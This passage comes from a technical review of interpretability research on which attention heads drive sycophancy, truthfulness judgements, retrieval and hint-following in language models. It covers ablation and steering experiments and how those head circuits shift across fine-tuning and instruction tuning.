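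For an answer readout, researchers could borrow the method Gao and colleagues used to isolate the small component that followed the answer letters. They computed the gradient of the logit difference between pairs of answer letters with respect to the residual stream, on many training prompts. They then found the few directions that accounted for at least 90% of the squared length of such gradients on other prompts. Researchers could do the same for "Yes" and "No", remove the resulting subspace from two behaviour directions, and see whether the head scores still agree.

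Vennemeyer and colleagues built a subspace for each behaviour from directions computed on nine datasets, then removed the subspaces. In later layers, sycophantic agreement became undetectable only when they removed its own subspace. In early layers, removing the subspace for genuine agreement also made sycophantic agreement harder to detect, as expected if the two behaviours start from a common agreement signal. They ran this test on the residual stream, and repeating it on head writes would show which heads supply the common signal.

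Even a shared direction that survives may play no role in the behaviour. Ying and colleagues separated general truth directions from specific ones by training a probe on all their datasets, removing its direction, and repeating. They then trained probes on single datasets using what remained. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering along most of the specific directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, by an average of 0.05 in log-probability. Steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, but they do not support the idea that the model uses the general direction to answer truthfully.

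#### Ablating across behaviours

A more direct test is to remove the heads found for each behaviour in turn and measure the effect on both. If one mechanism serves both behaviours, removing either set should impair both. Silencing Pandey's 13 shared heads was half of this test, and it changed only sycophancy. It would help to repeat it with the top heads from the true-or-false task alone, and to measure the logit difference as well as accuracy.

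Removing heads can still damage both behaviours because they share a readout. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* gives an example in Pythia-410M, a small base model. The paper selected eight heads using artificial prompts that varied how often two symbols appeared and asked for a yes or no answer. It then removed those heads while the model read 16 short reports and judged which of two states had more support, again answering yes or no. Accuracy on the reports fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for random heads from the same layers and 15.2 for heads chosen using the reports themselves.

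The heads had clearly carried over to a new task, but according to the paper, this result cannot distinguish heads that weigh evidence from heads that produce the words "yes" and "no". Other experiments in the paper suggest that the answer words matter. Heads chosen with "various" and "successful" as the possible answers removed 77% of the effect of symbol counts when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Choosing new heads for "cat" and "dog" raised the 38% to 64%, and the average overlap between the new and old sets was only 0.24 (heads in both sets divided by heads in either).

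#### Controlling the answer words

A control behaviour with the same answer words would directly test whether the shared heads belong to a readout. If the heads for sycophancy and for judging false statements also rank highest for an unrelated yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence contains a number, they probably do. Pandey's task without a correctness judgement is less decisive because removing the judgement can also remove the need for a positive or negative answer, so the fall from 13 shared heads to 5 could reflect either change.

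Reversing the question separates the two factors more cleanly:

| User's claim about Australia's capital | "Am I correct?" | "Am I mistaken?" |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Yes | No |
| Sydney | No | Yes |

Suppose a head's write changes by f when the claim is false and by n when the right answer is "No". Replacing the right claim with the wrong one then changes the write by f + n under "Am I correct?" and by f − n under "Am I mistaken?". The average of these changes is f, and half their difference is n. A researcher can rank the heads by f and by n separately and see which ranking matches the one from the true-or-false task. This assumes that the two contributions are additive and that the model handles the reversed question correctly, which small models may not always do.

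*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* reversed its question about the reports in the same way, so that a model could not score well by always giving the same answer. Pythia-410M's accuracy was 77% on single questions but only 60% when both versions had to be right, so testing only one wording can overstate a model's accuracy.

#### Comparing what the heads read

A head might also attend to different parts of the prompt for each behaviour. If it attends to the claim itself when the model judges a statement, but to "Am I correct?" when the model replies to a user, its high scores on the two tasks would reflect different operations. Pandey compared attention between right and wrong claims within the sycophancy task, but detecting this difference requires comparing attention between tasks.

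Attention weights show where a head reads but not whether that matters, so it helps to patch the head's attention pattern and values separately. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* swapped one or the other between prompts with different symbol counts. For representative heads in three of the four symbol arrangements, swapping the values reproduced most of the effect (scores of 0.85 to 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match), and swapping the attention pattern reproduced little (0.12 to 0.35). In the fourth arrangement, both mattered. If two behaviours use the same heads, but one depends on the heads' values and the other on their attention patterns, the behaviours are unlikely to share a single mechanism.

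#### Equal projections with unequal effects

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that projection onto a direction can fail to predict the effect of steering along it. Buchan presented Llama-3-8B-Instruct with both sides of each topic. On matters of taste, the model often agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which is stronger evidence of sycophancy than agreement with one side. On clear facts, it agreed that the Earth is round and rejected the claim that the Earth is flat.

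Buchan then steered the model along the difference between its mean activations before disagreeing and before agreeing. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89%, while agreement with correct facts fell by 14%. The starting rates were similar, at 93% and 96%, so they don't explain the gap. A test that used only the false version of each fact would have missed the drop in agreement with correct facts, because the model rarely agreed with false claims even before steering.

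At layer 8, the activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, less alike than those from random splits of the same data. Yet the steering direction projected almost equally onto both, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97, so a score based on projection would have rated it about equally relevant to each. Buchan suggests that the model's agreement on matters of taste may be shallower, and so easier to overturn.

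Another possibility is that a few attention heads carry the distinction and that it gets lost when their outputs are added into the residual stream. Buchan proposes testing this by steering single heads. If the distinction lies in the heads, steering the right ones should reduce sycophantic agreement without affecting agreement with facts. If it emerges only as the model writes its reply, steering heads at one layer should be no more selective than steering the whole stream. Buchan did not run this experiment, and the study's steering results come from a single model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. In Mistral-7B, the same kind of steering lowered sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little to compare the two kinds of agreement.

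## Whether the heads found for one behaviour are specific to it

A head can rank high for sycophancy because it affects nearly every behaviour. For example, if a head retrieves the answer to whatever the prompt asks, patching it will change sycophantic replies, but also answers about arithmetic and geography. Its high sycophancy score is correct, but calling it a sycophancy head would be misleading. Detecting this mistake requires scoring the head on other behaviours too.

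Interest in this question goes back to Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2024), which compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium, a base model. One task was completing sentences about John and Mary, and the other was naming the colour of an object in a list. The two circuits shared 78% of their attention heads, which Merullo and colleagues took as a sign that both tasks use the same algorithm. Li and Subramani object that heads needed for every task would produce the same overlap. The same objection applies to the heads that Pandey found for both sycophancy and judging false statements.

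### The specificity gap

Li and Subramani's measure compares removals. For a task A,

specificity gap = accuracy lost on A when A's own circuit is removed − mean accuracy lost on A when each other task's circuit is removed

A gap near zero means that removing A's circuit harms performance on A no more than removing another task's circuit does. The table gives an invented example with three tasks, with values in percentage points.

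| Task tested | Loss without A's circuit | Loss without B's circuit | Loss without C's circuit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 35 | 35 | 15 |
| B | 30 | 15 | 15 | −7.5 |
| C | 20 | 5 | 5 | −7.5 |

No circuit here is specific to its task. Task A is fragile, so it loses more than the other tasks whichever circuit the researcher removes. Removing A's circuit also lowers every task's score by 15 points more than removing B's or C's. Task A therefore has a gap of 15, but the three gaps average zero. They average zero whenever each loss is the sum of a task's fragility and a circuit's general destructiveness, so a positive average is evidence that particular circuits matter to particular tasks. A study that reports the gap for only one behaviour cannot average out these general effects.

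### Six tasks in five small models

Li and Subramani measured the gap on two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, the John-and-Mary task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of the ARC science questions. They tested Qwen3-4B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. They defined each task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the task's 1,000 examples. They then set the outputs of those components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples.

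They also tested whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that different examples of a task rely on the same components. Their measure, reuse, is the average share of an example's top components that belong to the task's circuit. A third measure, necessity, is how much more accuracy the model loses from removing the circuit than from removing a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, as a share of its normal accuracy. The table shows results for both of their gradient methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which often select different components.

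| | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Single MLP neurons, EAP-IG | Single MLP neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Mean gap with mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

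Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent across examples, but removing a task's own circuit did only slightly more damage than removing another task's. With single neurons, removing the task's own did far more damage, but few of the same neurons recurred from one example to the next. Mean ablation gave similar results, so the small difference for heads and MLP blocks is not caused by setting their outputs to zero.

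The necessity figures for EAP-IG are less reliable than the specificity gaps. Li and Subramani draw each random set from outside the circuit, and in Llama-3.2-3B the circuit for addition includes all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the random set. Some of the measured necessity may therefore reflect the importance of MLP blocks in general. The specificity gaps are unaffected because they do not use the random sets.

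Components can also recur across examples without determining which answer the model gives. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma-2-2B with features from sparse autoencoders. On the John-and-Mary task, 256 features recurred in at least half of the examples, and removing them all left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features made the correct name much less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name vary from example to example.

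### How far the result applies to heads

The small gaps don't necessarily discredit a list of heads for a behaviour, because MLP blocks could account for much of the result. These blocks make up nearly all of Gemma's EAP-IG circuits. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean expressions and for the John-and-Mary task were identical, so removing one is the same experiment as removing the other. A model that has lost most of its MLP blocks is also unlikely to do well on any task.

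The RelP results support this explanation. The paper reports each circuit's size and make-up, which is enough to estimate the share of a model's MLP blocks that each removal switched off.

| Model | MLP blocks in the average RelP circuit | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31% | 13.1 points |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 33% | 13.7 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67% | 0.1 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 77% | 1.1 points |
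| Qwen3-4B | 68% | −1.0 points |

Only the two Gemma models had a clear gap, and only their circuits left most of the MLP blocks in place when removed. With EAP-IG, which removed far more of Gemma's MLP blocks, the gaps in the same two models were 0.4 and 1.1. This suggests that the gap may depend on leaving the MLP blocks in place, but the two Gemma models are closely related and may differ from the others for another reason. Repeating the removals with heads alone would settle this.

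Li and Subramani also found 17 components that belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. Each circuit contained roughly 30 to 45 heads, so most of its heads were missing from at least one other circuit.

The three heads appear to have general roles. The head in layer 4 is an attention sink. Attention weights sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to copy often puts most of its weight on the first token. From the last position, this head put 76% of its attention on the beginning-of-text token, nearly eight times as much as on the body of the prompt. The head in layer 15 put 74% on the body, concentrated on digits in addition problems and on names in the John-and-Mary task. The head in layer 9 split its attention between the first token and the body, with more weight on the answer labels in multiple-choice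 questions. These attention patterns don't show what the heads contribute to the answer.

Another of Li and Subramani's experiments gives weaker evidence that heads are task-specific. For each pair of tasks, they separated the components shared by both circuits from those exclusive to one, using only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Most of the heads were in the exclusive sets. Removing a task's exclusive components usually harmed other tasks about as much as its own, and for three of the six tasks it did little more damage than removing a random set. Addition was the exception, losing 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, compared with 25% for the other tasks. So a head on only one task's list is not necessarily specific to that task. It may be there because of noise in the scores, or matter only in combination with other components.

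Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found much less overlap. They studied ten tasks in five base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and built circuits from the connections between components instead of the components themselves. The median overlap between two tasks was 0.11 (connections in both circuits divided by connections in either). Every circuit included all the MLP blocks, and most of the connections shared by all the tasks ran between MLP blocks, which they call an "MLP backbone". Excluding this backbone lowered the median overlap only to 0.10, so related tasks also shared other connections.

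They also measured how well one task's circuit performs another task. They kept the circuit's activations, replaced all others with activations from a corrupted prompt, and calculated the share of normal performance that remained. The median share was 0.11 between different grammar or vocabulary tasks, 0.14 between different tasks involving facts, reasoning or object tracking, and 0.01 or 0.05 across the two groups, depending on the direction. So a set of components that damages several tasks when removed may still be unable to perform more than one of them.

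### Heads that matter for one kind of task

Experiments that remove only heads provide more direct evidence, and some find strong specificity. In Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed small numbers of heads chosen for their importance to GSM8K maths problems. Removing one head reduced accuracy from 78.5% to 50.4% but left a measure of general performance unchanged. Removing five reduced accuracy to 30.1% and lowered general performance by 1.1 points. A few heads can therefore matter far more for one task than for others, although the paper also identifies "universal" heads.

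The retrieval heads that Gema and colleagues selected by Logit-Contribution Scoring matter for several retrieval tasks, but not for everything the model does. Removing them from Qwen3-8B lowered the score on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several passages, from 0.55 to 0.08. On BABILong, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts in a long text, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.20. Removing random heads changed the scores by at most 0.05. Arithmetic and recall of memorised facts stayed at their normal levels when the retrieval heads were removed.

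Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues, in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, tested three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight retrieval tasks that extract facts from company filings. For each task, they removed the highest-ranked retrieval heads and measured accuracy on all eight. Removing one task's heads also lowered accuracy broadly across the other tasks. Copying in the heads' normal outputs restored much or nearly all of the lost log-probability of the answer, while copying in the outputs of random heads, or of other heads in the same layers, did not.

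The two studies are compatible because specificity depends on the comparison tasks. The same heads can have a large gap when the comparison task is arithmetic and almost none when it is another retrieval task. Anand and colleagues also found that the tasks most easily damaged in one model tended to be the same in another (R² of 0.18 to 0.59 between pairs of models). The amount of damage each task's heads did was much less consistent between models (R² of 0.02 to 0.15). A large drop in accuracy may therefore depend as much on the task under test as on the heads.

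Chowdhary and colleagues searched Gemma-9B repeatedly for the heads behind judgements of grammar, arithmetic equations and word problems. With a lenient threshold for how often a head had to be selected, the sets for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20%. With the strictest threshold, there was very little overlap between any of the tasks. They conclude that each task has its own "super-heads".

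This evidence is weaker than that from the removal experiments. The heads found varied between searches, so a head that two tasks share could easily fall below a strict threshold in one of them. Word problems had no dominant heads, so low overlap with that task was almost inevitable.

### Lexical task heads

A head's output can also be specific to a task. Yang and colleagues call heads whose outputs describe the task "lexical task heads". These heads are mostly the same whether the task is presented through instructions or worked examples. Similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question, share many of them, while unrelated tasks often use different ones.

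A head that serves two tasks may write something different for each. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, head 25 of layer 16 writes words like "cities" when the task is to name a country's capital and words like "companies" when the task is to name a product's maker. A list of top heads would show it as common to both tasks but would not show this difference.

Yang and colleagues tested whether the difference matters. They took a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't indicate the task, and replaced the outputs of the lexical task heads with their average outputs on prompts that asked for capitals. Averaging removed any particular city but kept the signal for the task. When scaled up, these averages raised accuracy by similar amounts whether they came from prompts with instructions or with worked examples. Outputs of the same heads from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did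 not have this effect. Across 17 tasks, the heads accounted for 10% to 90% of performance.

Zeroing head 25 of layer 16 could harm both tasks and give the head a small specificity gap. Replacing its output for one task with its output for the other would show what it contributes to each. A finding that heads are not specific may therefore depend on the type of ablation. Li and Subramani's mean ablation used averages from prompts for the task under test, which would have preserved a signal like "cities". The test could detect information about particular examples but was poorly suited to detecting a head that identifies the task.

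### A general core with specific additions

Contextual entrainment is a model's tendency to repeat a word from earlier in the prompt when that word does not belong in the answer. For example, "Tokyo" becomes more probable after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". Niu and colleagues (2025) located heads that promote this tendency and argued that the heads were largely specific to each type of fact. Zheng and Shi (2026) tested that conclusion in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* on 19 relations in four broad families. The relations included country and capital, object and colour, and part and whole.

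Using a method similar to causal head gating, they learned a mask over the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and chose the 80 heads whose removal best restored the model's preference for the correct answer. They ran the search separately for each relation, for each family, and for a mixture of all the relations. The table gives the average recovery, where 1 means that removing the heads undid all the damage from the distracting sentence. Values above 1 mean that the model's preference for the correct answer over the distractor was stronger than it had been without that sentence.

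| How the 80 heads were chosen | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Mixture of all relations | 1.46 |
| The tested relation alone | 1.40 |
| The tested relation's family | 1.31 |
| The family, excluding heads from the mixed set | 0.96 |
| Heads that the single-relation searches rarely chose | 0.08 |

The mixed set worked about as well as sets tailored to each relation. On average, it shared 33 heads with a single-relation set, compared with 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi report that 75 of its 80 heads appeared in at least one single-relation set. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 19 random sets of 80 heads would together include about 63 of those 80.

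Heads found for one relation worked best on that relation, less well on others in the same family and least well on other families. Zheng and Shi describe each set of heads as a general core with additions for the family and for the relation. They removed these three parts in different combinations and found that the core added about 2.9 logits to the margin between the correct answer and the distractor, the family part 1.0 and the relation part 1.2. Adding these effects predicted the results almost as well as a model that allowed the parts to interact.

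The 19 relations are all versions of one behaviour, in prompts with one layout, so the core could consist of general-purpose copying heads. Two checks are evidence against this. Removing the mixed set barely affected ordinary fact completion and caused no notable loss on simple tasks that the model had to learn from examples in the prompt. Removing the single-relation sets harmed fact completion more. Zheng and Shi suggest that a search on one relation also picks up heads that help supply its facts, whereas a varied set of prompts favours heads that consistently promote the distractor. Searching for sycophancy heads across many topics and phrasings at once could help in the same way.

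Learning from examples shows a similar division. Yang, Cho and Inoue distinguish heads that recognise which labels are possible from heads that favour the correct one. The label-recognising heads were largely the same across datasets, while the heads that favour the correct label varied substantially. In three Llama models, removing the top 3% of label-recognising heads found on a sentiment dataset reduced accuracy to near zero on three other datasets. The effect was smaller on two more datasets and in the Qwen models.

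Retrieval heads may also include specialised subsets. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that the heads with high retrieval scores differed more between question answering and a summarisation task than between a real task and most of its artificial versions. But the scores measured attention to different things, such as a document's number in one case and a passage of its text in another, which may account for some of the specialisation.

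### One head with several functions

Some heads perform several unrelated functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one such head in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic model. Earlier research had found that it measures line length by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found two more functions when they examined it on ordinary text. The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also connects the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability".

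The researchers call such a head polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated functions. The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three functions, but the researchers treat this as a first check, not proof. One function they had identified was also unexpectedly limited, because the head attended strongly within years from 1000 to 1986 but not within later ones.

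A head can perform more than one function because its output is a vector with many dimensions. Suppose it writes (3, 0) when it joins the parts of a year and (0, 3) when it measures a line. Later components can read the two signals separately because the signals point in different directions. A single neuron always writes along the same direction and can change only the size of its output, so later components need input from other neurons to distinguish its functions.

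Head-level scores combine the two functions. In this example, the write norm is 3 for both, and zeroing the head removes both signals. A researcher would find that both tasks depend on the head and might wrongly infer a common mechanism. Comparing the directions of the writes would help here, since their cosine is zero. But the head that writes "cities" and "companies" also writes different vectors for different tasks, though it may be performing one function with different contents.

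Luger and colleagues studied a second head that seems to be of this kind. Earlier work had found that it selects the answer to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it appeared to pick out whatever the model was about to mention again. Its activations formed one continuous cloud, without clusters. Several kinds of "relevant content" that were nearly orthogonal in the residual stream became similar after passing through the head's key weights, which determine what it can match when attending. By contrast, for the year function of the polysemantic head, the closest matches were all about years. The researchers' best guess is that the second head has a single general function, though they cannot yet describe it precisely enough to test it on new text.

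Luger and colleagues propose showing that a head is polysemantic by splitting it into several heads with one function each and checking that together they reproduce the original. A researcher studying two behaviours could also remove only the part of the head's output that belongs to one of them, then test both behaviours.

### Reuse as a finding about the model

Low specificity is a failure only if each behaviour should have its own components. Li and Subramani point out that training may instead favour operations useful for many tasks. For example, a model that can retrieve an item from its context can do so for questions it has never seen, which may be part of how it generalises. If so, the heads shared by many tasks are worth studying for their own sake.

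*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that language models translate using representations that also serve tasks in a single language. If so, removing the heads most important for translation should harm those tasks too. To test this, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over translation prompts. Translation quality fell, and so did the models' ability to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in a single-language task. Replacing the outputs of random heads from the same layers had a smaller effect on that task. Heads that matter for every task could produce the same result, so a task far removed from translation would be a useful further comparison.

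Overlap is better evidence of a reused operation when researchers can identify the operation. All six tasks share Llama's attention sink, but it probably doesn't link addition to science questions in any interesting way. A head that fetches answer labels for several kinds of question would be more informative. If copying its output from one kind of question into another made the model choose the corresponding label, the head would be performing the same operation in both.

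Whether heads are specific to one behaviour matters when someone wants to change a model. If sycophancy depends partly on heads that also retrieve facts, switching them off may reduce sycophancy but also make factual answers less accurate. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to interventions that change a direction in the model's activations, since these can leave the rest of a component's output intact. For a head with several functions, steering or removing one direction in its output may be more selective than switching off the whole head.

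## How head scores change with tuning and model size

Fine-tuning adjusts the weights of an existing model, so head 3 of layer 8 is the same unit before and after training. Researchers can score every head on the same prompts at two checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) and compare each head's two scores. If most of the top-scoring heads also ranked at the top before training, the training probably relied on a mechanism the model already had, whereas many new heads at the top suggest that it may have built a new mechanism.

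This comparison can't show which part of the training caused a change, because two released checkpoints usually differ in data, objective and length of training. A list of top heads also misses much of what training can alter. A head can keep its rank even if its input changes, its output vector grows, or a later layer uses its output differently.

### Nine training recipes from one starting model

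Gupta and Gupta made the most detailed comparison of this kind, using passages that contradict a fact the model has memorised. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in nine ways and measured how often each version followed the passage. Their "base" model had already been instruction-tuned, so the results don't show what pretraining alone produces.

Five of the recipes used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training favours the ones with higher rewards. Three used supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given answers. The last used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. In this recipe, the preferred answer was the one that followed the passage.

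The main test used 1,089 facts that the starting model could complete from memory, with a false version of each fact put in the prompt. The table shows the share of answers that matched the prompt, counting only answers that matched either the prompt or memory. The head-by-head search for the eight most important heads was also repeated from scratch in six of the nine trained versions.

| Training | Followed the prompt | Starting model's top 8 heads still in the top 8 |
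|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 56.9% | 8 |
| GRPO, same reward, prompt that stresses evidence | 59.5% | 8 |
| GRPO, three other versions | 56.3% to 57.7% | not tested |
| SFT without contradictions | 58.3% | 7 |
| SFT with contradictory, ordinary and irrelevant passages | 60.2% | 7 |
| SFT mostly on contradictions | 62.0% | 7 |
| DPO | 64.6% | 7 |

Two random sets of eight heads would share about 0.2 heads on average. In Qwen2.5-3B, all four trained versions searched kept all eight heads, and the DPO version of the 7B model kept seven. A search on a matched task that required recalling facts from memory found none of the eight in either the 1.5B or the 3B model.

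DPO had a much larger effect on ConFiQA, the dataset that supplied its training pairs. The rate of following the passage rose from 58.6% to 96.4% in the 1.5B model, and from between 36% and 59% to at least 94% in Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini. Yet DPO kept seven of the eight heads in the 1.5B model, while a GRPO run that hardly changed the behaviour kept all eight. The list of heads therefore can't explain why the DPO model follows passages so much more often. The difference must come from how strongly the heads act, what input they receive, or what later layers do with their output.

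The top heads were also fairly specific to their task. Removing the eight heads for contradictory passages lowered the logit difference on that task by 6.76 and reversed the model's preference in 84% of cases. On the recall task, the same removal lowered the logit difference by 0.35 and reversed the preference in under 1% of cases. Removing the recall heads lowered it by 6.79 on recall and 1.90 on contradictory passages. This rules out the explanation that the top heads are simply needed for every factual question. A task that required reading a passage with no contradiction would be a stricter test, because it could show whether the heads for contradictory passages are general reading heads.

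#### Adding and subtracting the direction

Gupta and Gupta computed a behaviour direction in the starting model and in four trained versions. The starting model's direction was close to the other four, with cosines of 0.915 to 0.984. During DPO, 92% of the eventual gain on ConFiQA had appeared by step 160 of 800, and the cosine never fell below 0.968.

Without steering, the starting model followed the passage on 46.7% of 137 test questions, and the DPO model did so on 75.9%. Adding the direction raised the starting model to 56.9%, recovering 35% of DPO's gain without any training. Steering more strongly recovered 40% but changed the model's other predictions more than the researchers' limit allowed.

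Subtracting the direction had larger effects. In the DPO model, 42.5% of answers followed the passage after this subtraction, compared with 70.1% after subtracting random directions of the same length. In the model trained mostly on contradictions, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. Gupta and Gupta conclude that both gains largely depend on mechanisms the starting model already had.

Subtracting the direction lowered the rate of passage-following to 26.7%, far below that of the starting model, so it removed more than the gain from training. The model may need this direction to follow a passage at all, whether or not training worked by strengthening it. Subtracting the same amount from the starting model and comparing the drops would help distinguish these two roles. Subtraction also made the DPO model less decisive, with 41% of answers not clearly matching either source, compared with 27%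 for random directions.

#### What the recipes can't separate

The table's results for GRPO, SFT and DPO aren't directly comparable. Four of the five GRPO runs trained on ordinary questions, while DPO trained on contradictions. GRPO also learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question, and the researchers found no such differences for 61% of the training questions they checked. The cleanest comparison is between the SFT runs with and without contradictions, which used the same method and differed by 4.4 points on average over four paired runs because of the data.

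The size of the weight changes did not reliably predict the change in behaviour either. Across ten trained versions, the two were not significantly correlated, and the weights changed more in both SFT control runs than in either DPO run.

### From base model to chat model

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) also studies contradicted facts, comparing true base models with their instruction-tuned versions. It presents each false claim either as one blunt sentence ("Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball") or as a longer passage with invented supporting detail. The table gives the share of prompts on which the model accepted the claim, before and after instruction tuning.

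| Model | One sentence | Longer passage | Top 50 connections shared by both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% | 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% | 35 |

Tuning made the models much more sceptical of a bare assertion but barely changed their response to a detailed one. Eight or nine of the ten heads that scored highest on a gradient estimate were still in the top ten after tuning. In the base models, disabling the five heads that most favoured the prompt lowered acceptance by 31 to 83 percentage points, while disabling random late heads had almost no effect. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning reweights a circuit instead of rewiring it, though the overlap in connections for Qwen and Gemma fell in a range they had defined in advance as ambiguous.

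Instruction tuning made these models follow the prompt less, while DPO made Gupta and Gupta's models follow it more. Most of the top heads stayed the same in both cases, so a model can come to follow the prompt more or less without much change in which heads score highest.

The overlap in connections is also hard to judge without a baseline from within one model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) provides one for anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. Base and tuned versions shared about 0.64 to 0.66 of their top connections, while the circuits for low and high anchors within a single model shared 0.66 to 0.71. By this measure, instruction tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching between low and high anchors did.

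#### Same heads, stronger effects

Chen and colleagues offer the best evidence that tuning can strengthen one group of heads and leave another alone. Part of the doubling they found in the ten strongest opinion heads of Llama-3.1-8B could be a selection effect, because heads chosen for high scores in one checkpoint tend to score lower in another. The full set of early heads avoids this problem. Their effects in the two versions had a correlation of 0.68 and a regression slope of 1.33, which together imply that the spread of effects nearly doubled (1.33/0.68 = 1.96). The same calculation for the late answer-retrieval heads gives 1.05, so their spread barely changed.

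Tuning can also change what a head attends to. *Weight Patching* (2026) identified heads critical for following instructions in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-2-13B. In the tuned models, these heads put substantially more attention on the instruction than random heads did. In the base models, the same heads had a much lower, almost uniform attention ratio. Checking only whether the heads existed before tuning would miss this change.

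Yang and colleagues found that the heads whose output identifies the task were largely in the same places in the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and had comparable causal effects. However, the base models had fewer of these heads on most tasks.

The main counterexample comes from training on long worked solutions. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) rebuilt a model's circuit every 100 steps during SFT on mathematical reasoning. In both Qwen and Llama models, many heads in the middle and late layers joined the circuit, and most were still in it at the end. A head joins when its score crosses a threshold, so some of the new heads may have been just below it beforehand. Still, learning to write long solutions is a bigger change than learning to trust a passage, so it could plausibly involve more new heads.

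### Tracing a change to one stage of training

Unlike most developers, Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints as well as the base and finished versions of its Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models, which go through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) used these checkpoints in *Many Biases, One Circuit* to study "caving", in which a model that can answer a multiple-choice question switches to a wrong option because the prompt hints at it. The hint might be a user's opinion, an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the option or a wrongly labelled example.

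The same few heads accounted for much of the effect of all four hints. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, restoring the normal outputs of eight heads reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers, compared with at most 8% for random sets of heads.

#### The chat format can create a false difference

A base model has never learned the chat template. When Gupta and colleagues tested base and tuned versions in the chat format, tuning appeared to increase caving to hints in four models. But four of the six base models rarely answered correctly in that format even without a hint, so there were few correct answers for a hint to overturn. In plain text, which both versions can read, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models where it had appeared. Any comparison of head scores between a base and a chat model has the same problem, because a head's effect on a behaviour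 can't be measured when the format suppresses that behaviour.

After fine-tuning on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, the Llama-3.1-8B base model switched to the hinted answer in the chat format at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Restoring the eight heads found in Meta's chat model reversed 54% to 73% of these switches. The heads were evidently usable before the fine-tuning, which mainly taught the model to answer in the chat format.

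#### Swapping parts between checkpoints

The researchers then copied parts of one checkpoint into another, which tests a cause more directly than comparing two lists. They first copied the base model's query and output weights for the relevant heads into the tuned model, and caving hardly changed. These heads still received their input from the tuned model's other layers, so the result rules out only the heads' own query and output weights as the source of the difference.

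In the last stage of training, between DPO and the end of reinforcement learning, the hints' effect on the model's probabilities grew in 12 of 13 comparisons. In Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, giving each checkpoint the other's attention patterns for the same prompt moved the effect of a user's opinion 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. The patterns were swapped in the six layers just below the first heads that attend to the hinted letter.

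In Tulu, this result failed the control rule set in advance. Some random sets of six layers moved the effect just as far, and these sets included layer 17, which contains the main head that passes the hint on to the answer. A second round of controls excluded that layer, and none of its 20 random sets per model moved the effect by more than 30%. Both the middle layers and layer 17, a later layer that uses their output, seem to matter.

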